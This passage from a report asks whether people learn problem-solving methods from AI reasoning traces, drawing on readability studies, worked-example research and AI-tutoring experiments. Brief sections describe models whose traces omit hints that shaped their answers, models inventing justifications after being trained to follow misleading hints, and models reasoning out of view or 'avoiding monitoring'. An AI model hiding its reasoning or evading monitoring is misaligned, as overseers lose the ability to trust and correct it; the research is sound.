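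### Why this does not carry over directly to people

The experiments with student models support the first condition, because a student can't gain from a technique that its training text doesn't contain. But even that support is indirect, because some of the gain may come from learning to write longer or better organised working, which would help a model without teaching a human reader a new method.

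Student models also learn from far more traces than a user is likely to read. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its makers can collect. In *Compress-Distill*, the traces from the Qwen teacher average about 7,100 characters, or nearly 1,200 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about eight years to read them all. Even the 1,000 traces in the smaller experiment are more than most users would study closely, and the student model trained on its set five times.

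A student model also learns differently from a person. Training adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting each next token in the trace. A person may skim or lose interest, and has to notice the useful step, understand why it worked and remember it later. Results about which parts of a trace a model can do without may therefore not apply to people. In the shop repair, the abandoned time-zone theory is in the middle of the trace, where cuts did the student model no harm. A person might learn more from that passage than from any other, or might find it distracting.

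The students also began with a great deal of knowledge, so training may partly have drawn out abilities they already had, which a reader new to the subject would lack. At least in *Compress-Distill*, the material was also better than what users get, because the researchers had discarded every trace that led to a wrong answer. A user reads whatever the model produces and may not know which traces to trust.

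However, the experiments could understate how much people learn from a single trace. One trace would make little difference to a student model, but a person who carefully reads the three lines on 1071 and 462 may be able to find the greatest common divisor of any other pair of numbers.

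## Can people follow a trace, and does it show the model's real method?

The common-divisor reasoning is only three lines long. Raw traces are often far longer, and nobody edits them for readers. A user who gives up halfway won't learn the technique. A few researchers have shown traces to people, mostly to find out how readable they are, but none tested whether readers could later use the method themselves.

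### How people rate what they read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate a model's reasoning on five simple questions. Each question gave a short list of facts about a person and asked which facts overlapped in time. Participants also saw the model's answer.

Four groups of 25 people each read a different form of the reasoning. The first group read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, and the second read summaries of those traces, limited to 100 words. The third read explanations that another model wrote afterwards from the raw trace and the answer. The fourth read short reasoning that a program assembled from the relevant facts, so it was guaranteed to be correct. Scores run from 1 to 5.

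| | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces did worst on every measure. The gap in mental demand between raw traces and summaries narrowly missed statistical significance, but the gaps in understanding and frustration were clear. Even so, the raw traces' score of 3.46 for understanding is above the midpoint of the scale, so readers seem to have found them tiring but intelligible.

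Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each form of reasoning. Raw traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four, while the program's reasoning did worse than the summaries and explanations. Since people liked the raw traces least, this is another reason not to assume that people benefit from full traces in the way student models do.

These are opinions about readability, and a smooth summary might make people think they understood more than they did. The questions were also so simple that there was little technique to learn from them.

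*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested what readers understood from reasoning traces. Each of the 18 participants read three R1 traces, one as plain text and two in interactive displays. For the displays, another model sorted each trace into phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and summarised each phase. One display arranged the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline, and readers could click through to the original text.

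Participants' descriptions of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either display, compared with 1 for plain text. They also rated the block display as less work. With the blocks, 13 of the 18 participants found the step where the model became confident of its answer, compared with 11 with plain text and only 8 with the timeline. Reading times did not differ significantly, and nearly everyone judged the model's answer correctly in every format. The formats differed most when participants estimated what share of the trace was spent on checking. Their typical error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with the displays, but the displays showed the share, so this is weak evidence of better understanding.

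The amount of checking helps explain why raw traces are tiring. One problem asked how many hair clips someone sold in total, given 48 in April and half as many in May. R1 spent 65 percent of its steps checking and refining its answer. On a question about the years between two medieval events, it spent 88 percent. One participant noticed that R1 had already solved each problem by the end of the second phase, which "contains all the logic". Another admitted missing insights in raw traces because "I just give up on reading it". Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) similarly found long traces repetitive and lost track of the reasoning when a model went back to correct itself.

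More structure doesn't always help people check a solution. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people short GPT-5 solutions in six formats, and some of the solutions contained a planted error. When participants read plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of the correct solutions. When the format set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2 percent of the correct solutions. Even so, slightly more participants preferred the planned format. The solutions averaged about four steps, so the plain text was closer to a good summary than to a raw trace.

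Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Someone trying to learn a technique would want to remember that step, but participants often disagreed about which it was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats. It was lowest for the format that states a general template and then applies it to the problem, which participants also rated the hardest to understand. So even when a text spells out a reusable method, readers may not see which part of it matters.

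### A weaker model as the reader

Studies with people are slow and small, so some researchers use a weaker model as the reader instead. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models working on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of law school admission tests. They gave a much weaker model each problem and the first few sentences of a trace, and had it continue from there and answer. They repeated this with increasingly long portions, up to the whole trace.

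A trace's score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these portions, so a high score means that the trace becomes useful early. If the weaker model fails when it sees less than 60 percent of a trace and succeeds when it sees more, the trace scores about 0.4. If it succeeds from 20 percent onwards, the score is about 0.8. Some traces might score higher because the answer appears early, so the researchers also ranked the models using only portions that did not yet contain the answer, and the order was similar.

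The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 percent of the problems but came 11th of 12 on this measure, while OpenReasoning-32B solved only 58 percent and came second. Overall, more accurate models tended to produce somewhat less helpful traces, although Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 each solved 70 percent and came first and third. Longer traces also tended to help more, perhaps because concise ones skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

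A weaker model is a reasonable stand-in for a reader who can't yet solve the problem and needs the steps written down. If the model can't continue when given most of a trace, a beginner may find a gap there too. But unlike a person, the model processes every word, however repetitive the text is. R1's traces ranked third for weaker models, but people found them more frustrating than any alternative. A small model may also know things a beginner doesn't, or lack knowledge a beginner has.

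The measure also has little to do with learning. Roytburg and colleagues call it "transfer utility", but the weaker model works on the same problem with the trace available, whereas transfer in the psychologists' sense would require solving a new problem without the trace. The researchers did not test human readers. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which also passes parts of traces between models, likewise treats usefulness to a model and clarity to a person as separate questions.

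Future traces may contain fewer steps to follow. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI expects this to make models harder to monitor. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as already "excellent at avoiding monitoring".

### Does the trace report what produced the answer?

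A trace can be easy to follow but unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out what produced the answer. Anthropic tested faithfulness in April 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In cases where the researchers confirmed that a model had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1's 39 percent. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

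Anthropic acknowledged that the test was artificial, and the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down more of the reasoning it depends on.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) also gives reason for caution. Mehta ran a hint test on 11 models in December 2025 and found that only 20.7 percent of responses mentioned the hint. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because it includes cases where the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it.

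The trace can still affect the model's answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three open-weight models. One test asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the inserted text gave a reason to leave out Einstein. Across 50 such lists, the models normally included the expected name more than 99 percent of the time. With a plausible reason to omit it in the trace, R1 included the name 44 percent of the time, and the two Qwen models included it 7 and 14 percent of the time.

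Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the name was missing. R1 gave the inserted reason in only 35 percent of its replies, and the models often gave unrelated ones, such as wanting a diversity of fields. A model's later explanation can therefore read well without including the reasoning in its trace.

### An unfaithful trace can still teach

Unfaithfulness is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a model gave its answer, but it may not matter to someone learning a method. Suppose a model recalled that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, then wrote out the three steps of Euclid's algorithm as if it had worked through them. The steps would misrepresent where the answer came from, but a reader could still use the method on 1254 and 570.

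Textbook proofs often leave out the guesses, drawings and false starts that led to a theorem, but students can still learn from them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, where it suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that a model works on rather than as a story about how it reasoned. A scratchpad can contain useful working without recording everything that influenced the answer.

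A learner needs the method to be sound. Someone might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number, which gives the right answer, 1/4, but isn't a valid method. A reader who copies it will cross out the 2s in 12/24 and get 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. If a model did cross out the digits, a trace showing that step would be faithful and would still teach an error.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* measured how often right answers come with bad working. It used very small models trained on artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program could check every step. Right answers nearly always came with valid traces on problems no harder than those in training, but 31.6 percent came with invalid traces on the hardest problems. In more than half of these invalid traces, the arithmetic was correct but a step used the wrong quantities, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would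 have missed the mistake. The percentage doesn't carry over to today's much larger models, but the experiment shows that a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound method, especially on unfamiliar problems.

A trace can also be unfaithful and wrong. In another part of its hint experiment, Anthropic trained models to choose wrong answers by rewarding them for following misleading hints. The models followed the hints more than 99 percent of the time but, in most settings, mentioned them in less than 2 percent of traces. They often invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a model sees a hint that fish increases cancer risk, then argues at length that it does. Someone who trusted that trace would learn a false claim and a bad argument for it.

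Making a wrong trace clearer could do more harm. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive. Readers are safer when they can easily test a method they have learned. For example, they can try a way of finding software faults on a few other programs and will soon notice if it doesn't work, but they may not discover for years that a medical argument is bad.

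### The form most likely to teach

A short, correct step-by-step account would probably teach a human reader best of the forms researchers have tried, if it keeps the reason for each step. It doesn't have to show the model's real method. People rated summaries as much easier to follow than raw traces, and they were good at finding errors in short, plain solutions. A clear summary may therefore teach more than the raw trace it replaces, even though it contains less. This is an inference from ratings and comprehension tests, since none of these researchers gave readers a new problem to solve afterwards.

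A summary can also leave out too much. The weaker models generally did better with longer traces, and a summary of the shop repair might drop the argument that ruled out a time-zone error. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model writes separate steps that each make sense alone. This format is meant to help users check answers without keeping a long argument in mind, but it could also suit someone trying to learn the method.

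## When do people learn from worked examples?

A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. It is probably the closest thing to a reasoning trace that anyone has tested thoroughly. For decades, education researchers have had people study worked examples and then solve new problems without them, a test that the studies of trace readability left out.

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000), a review of this research, includes a typical worked example. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and the problem is to find the probability of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without putting the first back. In the solution, the probability of drawing red first is 3/5, because three of the five balls are red. The probability of then drawing white is 2/4, because two of the remaining four are white. Multiplying these gives 3/10. Someone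 who has followed this should be able to do the same with seven green marbles and four blue ones.

*Worked Examples*, by Adler, describes a typical experiment in which one group of students alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while another only solves problems. Both groups then take the same test, and the students who studied examples generally do better. Researchers call this the worked-example effect. It surprised many teachers, who had assumed that people learn to solve problems by solving a lot of them.

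### Why studying a solution can beat finding one

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas, 1998) illustrates the theory with a problem in which a car accelerates steadily from rest for one minute, reaching 2 kilometres per minute, and students must find how far it travels. A beginner usually works backwards. Distance is average speed multiplied by time, but the problem doesn't give the average speed, so the student has to find that first. It is half the final speed, or 1 kilometre per minute, so the car travels 1 kilometre.

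During this search the student has to remember the goal, the known values, the gap between them and the equations that might close it. That leaves little working memory for noticing what kind of problem this is and which steps suit it, so a student can reach the right answer and learn very little. A worked example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on the steps. They may then form what psychologists call a schema, a memory of a type of problem and how to solve it.

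For years the evidence for this explanation was mostly indirect. Researchers predicted that a teaching method would reduce the load on working memory, found that students learned more from it, and took the result as support for the theory. Later experiments also asked students to rate their mental effort, usually on a nine-point scale.

In 1985 Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on algebra. The first compared school students in Years 9 and 11 with university students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and more easily told apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. The other four tested worked examples as a substitute for solving problems. Studying the examples took considerably less time, and students who studied them then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. In the fifth experiment, which gave both groups equal study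 time, the group that studied examples took about half as long on similar problems and made a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes, *Sweller, J., & Cooper, G. A. (1985). The Use of Worked Examples*.

These gains appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. In an invented example, a student has studied how to find a in (a + b)/c = d by multiplying by c and then subtracting b. The same steps will find p in (p + q)/r = s, but not in p/r + q = s, where the student has to subtract q before multiplying by r. Sweller and Cooper suggested that students may form general rules only after considerable practice with a wider range of problems. If traces work in the same way, a reader may learn to repeat what the model did on a near-identical task but fail when the task changes slightly.

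### How large is the effect?

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies covering primary school to university. On average, worked examples improved performance by 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student given examples would score higher than about 68 percent of students who only solved problems. That is a worthwhile gain for a change in teaching materials, although Learning and the Brain points out that not all the studies found effects in the same direction.

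The figure doesn't measure how much a trace would teach, partly because the other students were practising, which also teaches. A user who receives only an answer has no solution to study and, unless they tried the task before asking, no practice. Adding a good worked example to a bare answer might therefore help by more than 0.48. But a raw trace differs from a good worked example in several ways that could reduce or remove the benefit.

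### Explaining the steps to oneself

Worked examples often show what to do without explaining why. *Self-Explanations*, by Chi, Bassok and colleagues, discusses a physics textbook example in which a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot. The text tells students to consider the forces on the knot but doesn't say why. All three strings pull on the knot, and since the knot isn't moving, their pulls must cancel out. A student who misses this may follow every equation and still not know where to start when the strings are arranged differently.

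In this 1989 study, eight students talked aloud as they studied three such examples, then solved 19 problems. The researchers compared the four most successful students with the other four.

| Average per student | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the physics, per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Score on problems like the examples | 96% | 62% |
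| Score on harder problems from the textbook | 68% | 30% |

The more successful students gave reasons for steps, worked out their consequences and connected them to Newton's laws. They and the less successful students had described those laws equally well before seeing the examples, so that knowledge alone doesn't account for the difference. But the study had eight students and grouped them by how well they did, so it can't show that explaining caused the better scores.

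A later experiment described by Atkinson and colleagues gives better evidence that explaining examples helps people learn from them. Renkl and three colleagues gave half of their participants about 15 minutes of training in explaining the steps of worked examples on compound interest. These participants explained far more of what they read than the others and did better on new problems. But few people seem to explain examples well without training. When Renkl observed college students studying examples, most spent little time on them and explained them superficially or not at all.

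Simply asking people to explain each step is less reliable. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less when they came with such prompts. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarises an earlier, more favourable meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, in which prompts had an effect of 0.79 when people studied ordinary text and 0.36 when they studied worked examples. The material being studied may explain part of the disagreement. In another experiment in Atkinson and colleagues' review, training in self-explanation helped people with algebra word problems but not with rearranging equations, perhaps because a routine procedure leaves little to explain.

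### Variety, layout and practice

People usually need more than one example to learn from. Atkinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Reed and Bolstad taught college students to solve problems about people working at different speeds. Students who saw a simple example and a complex one did better than those who saw a single example with written instructions. The stories in the examples matter too, because beginners tend to judge a problem by its story. Quilici and Mayer gave some students several different stories for each type of statistical problem and gave others nearly the same story every time. The students who saw different stories were better at choosing the right statistical test for a new problem.

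Whether a worked example helps can depend on its layout. Tarmizi and Sweller found that geometry examples lost their advantage over practice when students had to go back and forth between a diagram and a separate explanation. The advantage returned when the researchers wrote the explanation into the diagram. In a series of experiments, Catrambone found that people coped better with new problems if the example grouped its steps by purpose. Labeling each group was enough to produce this benefit, even if the label conveyed little.

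Learners also benefit from completing part of an example themselves. Stark left blanks in worked examples, asked students to work out what was missing and then told them whether they were right. These students explained more and applied the methods better to new problems than students given complete examples, although an earlier experiment by Paas had found no such difference. Teachers can extend this idea by leaving out more steps in each new example until the learner solves a whole problem alone, a method called fading.

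Practice seems to work best soon after the example. Trafton and Reiser taught programming with six examples and six exercises. Students who did each exercise right after the matching example later solved new problems faster and more accurately than students who read all the examples first. In some later experiments, students who only studied examples did as well on an immediate test as students who also practised, so a reader can learn something without practising. But Atkinson and colleagues see examples as most useful early on, while people are still comparing each new problem with one they have seen or following rules they can put into words. People need practice to become fast and reliable.

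### What the learner already knows

Worked examples mainly help beginners. According to Likourezos and Kalyuga, research has established an expertise-reversal effect, in which more knowledgeable learners do better when they solve problems themselves. They no longer need to search for a method, so a full solution gives them extra text to read and takes time they could have spent practising.

As Adler explains, Barbieri and colleagues found no consistent relationship between prior knowledge and the benefit of worked examples. Some studies found that beginners gained more, others found that more knowledgeable students did, and some found no difference.

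### Watching can raise confidence without raising skill

People who watch someone do a task may also think they have learned it when they haven't. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, showed people a short video of a physical skill either once or 20 times in a row. They collected predictions of how well viewers would do on a first attempt, then measured real attempts. In the darts experiment, one group made the predictions and another threw the darts, while in the other two experiments everyone did both.

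| Task and scale | Predicted after 1 viewing | Predicted after 20 | Actual after 1 | Actual after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalking (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls (0 to 100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Repeated viewing raised people's predictions of their own performance every time, but none of the small differences in actual performance was statistically significant. In another experiment, people watched a juggler 20 times and then held the juggling pins for a minute without throwing them. Holding the pins made them lower their estimate of how much they had learned, but writing an explanation of what the juggler did had no such effect.

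Kardas and O'Brien's results apply only partly to traces. Their experiment on pulling a tablecloth from under dishes also included written instructions, and people who had these for 60 seconds were no more confident than people who had them for five. A trace is text, so rereading it may not create the same illusion of skill. The tasks were also physical, and each person had only one attempt. The researchers leave open whether repeated viewing would help people learn faster once they began to practise.

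The evidence is mixed on whether people are overconfident about skills they learn by reading. Atkinson and colleagues mention that students often think they understand an example when they don't, but Adler cites a few studies in which worked examples made schoolchildren less overconfident. Either way, a person's belief that a trace taught them a technique is poor evidence that it did.

### How a typical trace compares

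Comparing traces to worked examples means extrapolating from research on lessons and textbooks. The largest difference is that a raw trace includes the search for a solution, which a worked example leaves out. The solution to the problem about coloured balls takes a few lines, whereas a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, much of it checking. To follow it, a reader has to remember which approaches the model has tried, which it has dropped and which remain open. That is easier than doing the search oneself, but it uses some of the working memory that a worked example is supposed to free.

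Dead ends also make traces harder to learn from. Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone worked better than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Teaching materials normally label incorrect examples as incorrect, but someone reading a trace may follow a mistaken idea for several paragraphs before the model rejects it. A reader who stops too early may remember the mistake as the method.

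But traces may have an advantage over textbook examples because they often include reasons. The trace of the shop repair, for instance, included the argument that ruled out a time-zone error. The better students in Chi and colleagues' study had to supply this kind of reasoning themselves. A trace that includes it might help readers who wouldn't have thought of it, though they may remember a reason less well if they read it than if they work it out themselves.

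A raw trace usually has no labels showing which steps belong together. If the model used tools, the reader may also have to look back and forth between the trace and a separate tool log, as students do with a diagram and its explanation. Trace summaries avoid some of these problems because they are shorter and omit most of the search. The displays in *ReTrace* come closer still to the examples that Catrambone found effective, because they sorted steps into named phases.

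Traces also don't set any practice. The model has solved the problem by the end, so the reader has nothing left to try. Traces don't include deliberate blanks either. Any gap is a step the model didn't write down, and a reader who guesses it gets no feedback. The variety of examples depends on what the user asks. Someone with one broken report sees one trace, while someone who repairs software all week may see dozens, perhaps all about the same program.

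A well-designed textbook example suits beginners because it leaves out whatever they don't need. A raw reasoning trace requires the reader to pick out the useful steps, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Beginners, who normally benefit most from worked examples, may therefore be the least able to learn from a trace.

Finally, most users want their task done. Renkl's students studied passively even in an experiment about learning, and someone waiting for a fixed sales report has less reason to study than they did. If Google's account of its Gemini app users is typical, many people never open the trace.

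### Casual and motivated readers

The research predicts that a casual reader will gain little lasting skill. Suppose the shop owner skims the trace while waiting for the repair, and a month later another report leaves out everything sold on the 31st. The owner might remember to count the sales in the database first, because the new fault has almost the same structure as the old one. If customers stop receiving confirmation emails, the owner is much less likely to think of checking the mail server's records. That check would show whether the shop had sent the emails, just as the database showed whether it had recorded the sales. If the owner remembers anything more general, it may be the name of a method, such as the Euclidean algorithm. Knowing the name isn't a skill, but the owner could use it to look up a proper lesson.

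A motivated reader can supply most of what a trace lacks. Suppose a trainee saves 30 traces about different kinds of software faults, reads each one up to the first test result, covers the rest and guesses what the model will do next. They write down why each useful check was worth making, skip the repetition, and then repair similar faults without help. This adds variety, self-explanation, blanks and practice, and the traces provide the feedback. Based on the research, the trainee should learn to handle faults similar to those in the collection. They might also manage less familiar ones if the examples were varied enough, but that is much less certain because the gains in Sweller and Cooper's experiments were so narrow.

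It would be hard to say how much of this learning came from the traces, because the trainee chose which traces to study and also practiced a good deal, which would have taught them something anyway. For a harmless skill, they could have asked the model for a short lesson with exercises, which would probably have taught them more in less time.

The prediction is also weaker for some skills. Most of the experiments used mathematics, physics or programming problems with clear right answers. Software repair is fairly similar, because a trainee can run the program and see whether the fault is gone. When results are slow or ambiguous, practice gives less feedback, and a reader may rehearse a bad method without knowing it. Laboratory work also depends on hands-on knowledge, so the studies of dart throwing and moonwalking may be a better guide to it than the algebra studies.

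## Do people keep a skill after learning it with an AI?

In several experiments, people worked on a task with an AI and were then tested without it. The results were mixed. High-school students who practised mathematics with a plain chatbot did worse afterwards than students who had never had one, and programmers learned less about an unfamiliar tool when an assistant helped them. But people who practised cover letters with an AI later wrote better ones alone. None of these experiments compared people who saw a reasoning trace with people who didn't, so they are indirect evidence about traces. They are better evidence of which ways of using an AI leave a person with a skill.

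### Students with a plain chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty ordinary classes took part, and the four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics.

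In each session, students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help. During practice, one randomly chosen group could also use GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another group could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but followed instructions that teachers had helped design. The remaining students had no AI.

GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48 percent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss, but the large gain in practice did not lead to a similar gain on the exam. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

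The exam followed directly after the practice, so the GPT Base group had probably learned less in the first place rather than forgotten more. Their classmates without AI also got useful practice solving problems with their books and notes. The GPT Base students could ask a ChatGPT-style program to explain any step, but on average they still did worse on the exam than those classmates. If people treat reasoning traces the same way, showing them may not teach users much.

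AI-written explanations can teach mathematics in other circumstances. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. Participants received worked solutions from ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. The ChatGPT group's learning gain was 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for the group without help. ChatGPT's help also produced larger gains than the tutors' help, though the difference could have been due to chance. Part of the contrast with the Turkish experiment comes from the comparison group, since it is much easier to improve on no help than on a textbook and notes.

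### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had more than a year's experience with Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half the participants had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task.

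Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in code. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (0.74 standard deviations). Shen and Tamkin describe this as 17 percent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster, but all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

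The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Finding errors is similar to finding security flaws, so the result suggests that people who rely on an assistant may learn less of that sensitive skill too.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the participants who had the assistant by how they used it.

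| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
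| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. People who ask good questions may also learn quickly, so the table can't show that asking caused the higher scores. But the four who delegated everything and the two who asked questions afterwards are worth comparing, because both groups let the assistant write the code. They differed mainly in what they did once they had it, and the group that asked questions took only about four and a half minutes longer.

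Someone who receives a reasoning trace with an answer can similarly take the answer and move on, or work out how the model reached it. The trace saves them from having to ask questions, but that may not help them learn. The participants who did well chose what to ask, and presumably asked about what they hadn't understood, whereas a trace contains whatever the model happened to write down.

Thinking of a question also takes effort. Some participants spent several minutes on a single query, rereading the instructions and rewording their question. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this helped participants learn, and they expect larger losses in learning with AI agents, which need fewer questions from users. Agents also tend to produce long traces and tool logs, so users may do the least reasoning themselves when they have the most to read.

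In the experiment's first pilot, 35 percent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings in the next pilot only reduced the share to about a quarter, so Shen and Tamkin moved to a platform where they could record screens. Studies of whether reasoning traces teach skills will need similar precautions, because participants who secretly consult a model during the final test will seem to have learned more than they did.

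### Better cover letters with less effort

The most favourable results come from writing. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments on cover letters. Participants first rewrote a poor letter, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. The practice stage that followed differed between groups. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI, and the researchers scored it on the five principles.

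The first of these experiments had 2,238 participants. Some practised with a tool that instantly rewrote a letter according to the principles, some practised alone, and some skipped the practice. People who used the tool typed far less while practising and reported less effort, but their final letters scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of people who practised alone. When 87 percent of participants returned the next day to write another letter, the advantage was 0.41 standard deviations.

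In the next experiment, 2,997 people wrote a practice letter and came back a day later to improve it. One group used the AI tool, another searched Google for examples and tips, and a third received comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. On the final letter, which everyone wrote alone, the AI group scored 0.46 standard deviations above the Google group and 0.20 above the editor group.

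The last experiment, with 2,003 participants, is the most relevant to traces because one group only read a letter that the AI had rewritten, without being able to edit it. Their own letters then scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those of people who had practised alone, and about the same as those of people who had practised with the tool. The readers had also spent about three minutes less practising than the people who worked alone. When Lira and colleagues contacted some of the participants again a day later, the readers were still ahead by 0.32 standard deviations.

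Most people don't expect this result. When Lira and colleagues showed the design of the first experiment to 150 people who hadn't taken part, nearly two thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. The participants didn't notice what they had gained. Those who had only read an example thought they had learned about as much as those who had practised alone, so they showed no sign of the overconfidence that repeated viewing produced in the darts and moonwalking experiments.

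There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The tool followed the same five principles that the scoring rewarded, so the example showed participants what would earn points. GPT-4o did the scoring, although its scores agreed well with those of two human raters and Claude. When other people read pairs of letters and chose the one more likely to win an interview, the differences were smaller. In the first experiment they chose the AI group's letters 54 percent of the time and the letters of people who had practised alone 50 percent of the time. They saw no difference between the AI group and the people who had worked with an editor.

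Practising alone was also easy to improve on, because a day later people who had done it wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. In the mathematics and programming experiments, by contrast, the people without AI seem to have learned a good deal from working through the tasks.

### Why the results differ

A reader can see that a finished cover letter uses short sentences and puts the main qualifications in a list, and can do the same in the next letter. But the answer 21 doesn't show a reader how to find a common divisor. Lira and colleagues warn that an example may be less informative in mathematics or programming because the final answer often doesn't reveal the process behind it.

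Reasoning traces might fill that gap. If a trace shows the steps behind a mathematical answer as clearly as a letter shows good style, a reader might learn the method almost as easily. This is probably the best argument in the research on AI and learning for taking the worry about traces seriously, but it depends on the trace being as easy to study as a one-page letter. Many raw traces are much harder to study, as the people who rated DeepSeek-R1's traces found.

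Participants in the cover-letter experiments also knew what to look for. They had just had a lesson on the five principles, and they saw an example that applied those principles, along with one AI-written suggestion for improvement. Most users who open a trace have had no such lesson. They have to notice that a step illustrates a broader principle, which few of the students who read about the general and the fortress did unprompted.

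Whether people keep a skill also depends on how they used the AI. Someone who copies a solution to a mathematics problem practises copying. Someone who asks why a line of code is necessary has to find the part they don't understand, and someone who studies a good letter compares it with what they would have written. Reading a trace could resemble any of these, depending on how motivated the reader is.

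People can sometimes apply principles they learned from examples to quite different tasks. In *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval* (2026), participants practised writing recipes with the help of examples, then applied what they had learned about structuring instructions to furniture assembly. The examples came from other learners and were better than the participant's own work but still within reach. That suits teaching, but a reasoning trace is different because the model works at whatever level the task requires. The five versions of the practice seem to have worked about equally well, so the result supports learning from examples in general rather than any particular kind of AI help.

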